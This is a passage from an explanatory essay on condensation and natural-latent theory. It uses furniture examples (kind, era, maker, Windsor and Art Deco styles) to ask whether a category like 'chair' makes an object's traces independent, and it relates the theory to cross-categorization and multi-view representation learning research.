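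Eisenstat's theory guarantees a two-way correspondence when two people have perfect condensations of the same traces. For every group, the combination of one person's latent for that group and their latents for all larger groups containing it determines the other person's corresponding combination, and vice versa.

The narrower latents need not match by themselves. Suppose there are only two eras. Alice records the era directly, while Bob records whether a piece comes from the era that collectors prefer for its kind, which is the earlier one for chairs and the later one for lamps. Anyone who knows the kind can translate between the two records, but someone who doesn't can infer nothing about the era from Bob's "preferred". Both arrangements are perfect, and the theory gives no reason to favor Alice's.

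The kind is different because its group is the full set of traces, which no larger group contains. Alice's latent for that set must therefore determine Bob's by itself, and vice versa.

### Recovering natural latents

Two researchers proved in 2026 that any approximate condensation supplies an approximate weak natural latent for any set of traces. This latent combines every latent that affects at least two traces in the set. For all five traces of the furniture, it combines kind, era and maker, so the fused latent is a weak natural latent.

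Strong redundancy requires more. A strong natural latent can be recovered for a set of traces when nearly all the information they share is in latents that affect the whole set. The furniture has several:

| Traces | Strong natural latent |
|---|---|
| Use and any other trace | Kind |
| Words and invoice | Kind |
| Price and invoice | Kind |
| Words and price | Kind and era |
| Shape, words and price | Kind and era |
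| Shape and invoice | Kind and maker |
| All five | None |

No single variable can be recovered from each of the five traces and also make them independent of one another. Anything recoverable from use alone is part of the kind, and the kind doesn't account for the era, which words and price both reflect.

The bare kind therefore mediates between six of the ten pairs of traces. If this pattern were accurate, it would support Wentworth and Lorell's claim that "lots" of properties become independent. But the pattern overstates how much the kind mediates, because it assumes that nobody pays more for a famous maker. If each maker worked in only one era, the invoice would vary with the era, as words and price do, and the kind would mediate only between the four pairs that include use.

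Conversely, a strong natural latent can serve as the broadest latent of a condensation, with everything else in private latents for single traces. The score's error may be up to twice the natural latent's error, because the mediation and redundancy errors both contribute. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is then a special case of Eisenstat's agreement result.

### Traces that won't condense

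Demski warns that some variables have no good condensation, even approximately. For example, suppose a shop sells dining chairs and garden chairs, and the ones with cushions are the dining chairs with arms and the garden chairs without arms. The three traces are whether a chair is for dining or the garden, whether it has arms, and whether it has a cushion. Each trace has 1 bit of entropy and any two have 2 bits, so a perfect score rules out a latent shared by two traces. But without shared latents, a question about all three takes 3 bits, although 2 would be enough, because any two traces determine the third.

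Exceptions cause a milder problem. In the dealer's shop, making style a shared latent uses 0.469 extra bits for a question about the legs alone and 0.258 for one about legs and price. Leaving style out uses no extra bits for the legs alone and 0.320 for both. The better choice depends on how often people ask about both traces together. Condensation in general depends on such joint questions, so a buyer who only asked about one trace at a time would have no use for a shared concept.

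Eisenstat's 2026 survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation*, describes a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. A latent must be recoverable from any set of more than k of its traces, for some fixed number k, rather than from each trace alone. If, for any two shared latents, one latent's group of traces also contains more than k traces that the other's lacks, then the latents of two such condensations match one to one, approximately. Without this separation, each latent in one condensation is still determined by a small set of latents in the other.

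For the furniture, kind and era differ by only two traces, use and invoice, so the one-to-one match is possible only if any two relevant traces are enough to reveal each variable. If it takes three traces to be fairly sure of a style, as it might in the dealer's shop, the observers would need more traces that depend on the kind but not the style.

Counting traces can also mislead. Eisenstat notes that we learn less about the shape of a region from the colours of many neighbouring points than from those of the same number of scattered points. Likewise, three measurements of one chair leg are hardly three separate pieces of evidence about the chair's style. The survey suggests replacing the count with a relation that reflects how informative a set of traces is, but leaves open where that relation should come from. Its worked example uses biased dice, and Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples,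 which real furniture would provide.

### Several ways to sort the same objects

Psychologists had already considered using several systems of categories at once. In 2011 Patrick Shafto, Charles Kemp, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model of cross-categorization, or sorting the same objects in more than one way. A whale, for example, belongs with bears by anatomy and with sharks by habitat. The model divides the features into groups and sorts the objects separately for each group. Within a group, it treats the features as independent once an object's category is known. It infers both the groups and the categories from the data.

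This resembles condensation, except that each feature belongs to exactly one group. A chair's shape depends on both its era and its maker, but the model would have to group shape with either the price or the invoice. The kind is a bigger problem, because if use and shape were in different groups, the model would treat them as unrelated even though they share 3 bits of information about the kind.

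The restriction does less harm when every object is a chair and researchers record the shape as many separate features. Cross-categorization could then group the outline of the back with the price and the catalogue's words, and the joints with the invoice. It is therefore a reasonable way to look for style and maker within one kind, but a poor model of how these variables relate to the kind itself.

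### Finding the variables without the table

An observer who saw only the traces would have to discover which variables affect which traces. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* for several simultaneous sources of data, called views. Each view depends on only some of the latent variables, and the latent variables may influence one another. They prove that contrastive learning, with one encoder per view, can recover the information shared by any set of views, up to a smooth one-to-one relabelling.

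Comparing the words with the price would then recover kind and era as one block, and comparing the shape with the invoice would recover kind and maker as another. Yao and colleagues also give rules for combining such results. The two blocks share only the kind, so an observer could isolate it without being told which objects are chairs.

The guarantee makes the demanding assumptions that the latents are continuous, which suits a date better than a kind, and that each view determines every latent that affects it. Karakasis and Saad list as an open problem the case where all the views together determine the common factor but no single view does. They know of no theory that guarantees its recovery and no algorithm for finding it. Strong redundancy is therefore required here too. Discrete categories are easier in one respect, since latent class analysis can handle exceptions when there are enough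 traces.

Newer papers address other parts of the problem. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the individual variables inside a shared block, which would separate the era from the kind. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) allows part of a shared latent to have no effect on one of the views, as when the maker does not affect the price. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) considers data in which only two views appear together at a time. Furniture records are often like this, since an auction house may keep photographs and prices while a museum keeps photographs and descriptions.

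### Is "chair" still the concept under test?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the repair answers a different question. The original question was whether an object's traces are independent for someone who knows that it is a chair. If they are independent only for someone who also knows the era and the maker, the answer is no, even if the larger system works well. The claim also can't be refuted if its defender can always add another variable.

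Condensation answers the complaint about adding variables fairly well. Suppose a defender gave each of a million chairs a serial number and used it as a latent variable for every trace. Every question would then require at least 20 bits, even one about how people sit. The number would also have to be recoverable from every trace, and nobody can work out a chair's serial number from its price. Two perfect condensations must agree in the way Eisenstat proved, so a defender can't choose freely among them. Defenders still have some freedom in real cases, because no condensation is perfect and someone has to decide which traces to record and how large an error to accept.

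The charge of changing the subject is harder to answer. In the furniture example, "chair" fails to mediate between shape and price, and adding the era to a different latent doesn't change that. The best reply is that the kind remains in the new system as the component common to all the traces. It is also the only component that two people with perfect condensations are certain to share without further context. This goes beyond Theorem 1, which guarantees only that a full explanation of the traces contains the kind. A person who says "chair" would then be naming a real part of the shared structure, but not all of it.

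This reply works only if the kind includes everything the traces have in common, and that could be too much. A high chair differs from a dining chair in its shape, use, name, price and line on the invoice. What the traces have in common would then distinguish high chairs from other chairs, so it would be narrower than "chair". Kitchen chairs seem to be a better case for the defender, since the students in Rosch and colleagues' study described almost the same movements for them as for chairs in general.

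One of the traces might also not reveal the kind. A chair or a lamp could cost £90, so an observer who saw only the price couldn't tell which it was. "Chair" would then be common to at most the other four traces. The defender could leave price out of the test, but price is the trace most likely to stay correlated with the others, so leaving it out would make the category look better than it is.

### Windsor chairs and Art Deco lamps

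Some styles exist in only one kind of object, while others appear in several. The Windsor style, in which the legs and back spindles fit into holes in a solid wooden seat, is found only in seating. Art Deco, which flourished in the 1920s and 1930s, appears in chairs, lamps, radios, jewellery and buildings.

Condensation gives a reason to treat a style like Windsor as a separate variable instead of splitting "chair" into narrower kinds. If people sit on Windsor chairs as they sit on others, the style can't be inferred from use, so it belongs only to the traces that do reveal it. The style can be a latent that makes sense only for chairs, because the theory allows narrower latents to depend on broader ones. If one object in eight is a chair, and half of all chairs are Windsors, the extra latent adds only 0.125 bits on average once the kind is known.

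For Art Deco, a fused latent would be wasteful. Eight kinds and four styles make 32 combinations, and if someone learned each one separately, seeing a hundred Art Deco lamps would not help them predict what an Art Deco chair looks like. With a separate style variable, they could expect the chair to have outlines and materials similar to those of the lamps.

However, condensation can't establish from the traces of single objects that a chair and a lamp share a style. If Bob swapped the style labels for lamps but not for chairs, his score would stay the same, as it did when he recorded "preferred" eras, because the labels would still divide the objects within each kind correctly. The theory therefore doesn't distinguish a single style shared by chairs and lamps from a chair style and a lamp style that happen to have the same name.

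Comparing different kinds of artifact could help settle this. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that sufficiently varied classes of observations can reveal the hidden concepts behind them, and which classes have which concepts, without assumptions about the type of concept. Art Deco should allow many such comparisons because it appears in kinds that otherwise have little in common. Windsor applies to chairs but not lamps, so an observer would have to find it by comparing chairs with one another.

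Another possibility is to choose traces from more than one object. Suppose a hotel furnishes each room in a single style, and a researcher records the shape and price of the chair and of the lamp in every room. The kinds no longer vary, because each room has one chair and one lamp. If the chair's legs help to predict the lamp's base, the style is the latent for all four traces, in the role that the kind had before. A difference between Windsor and other wooden chairs would appear only in the chair's two traces, unless the hotel also matched its lamps to its Windsor chairs.
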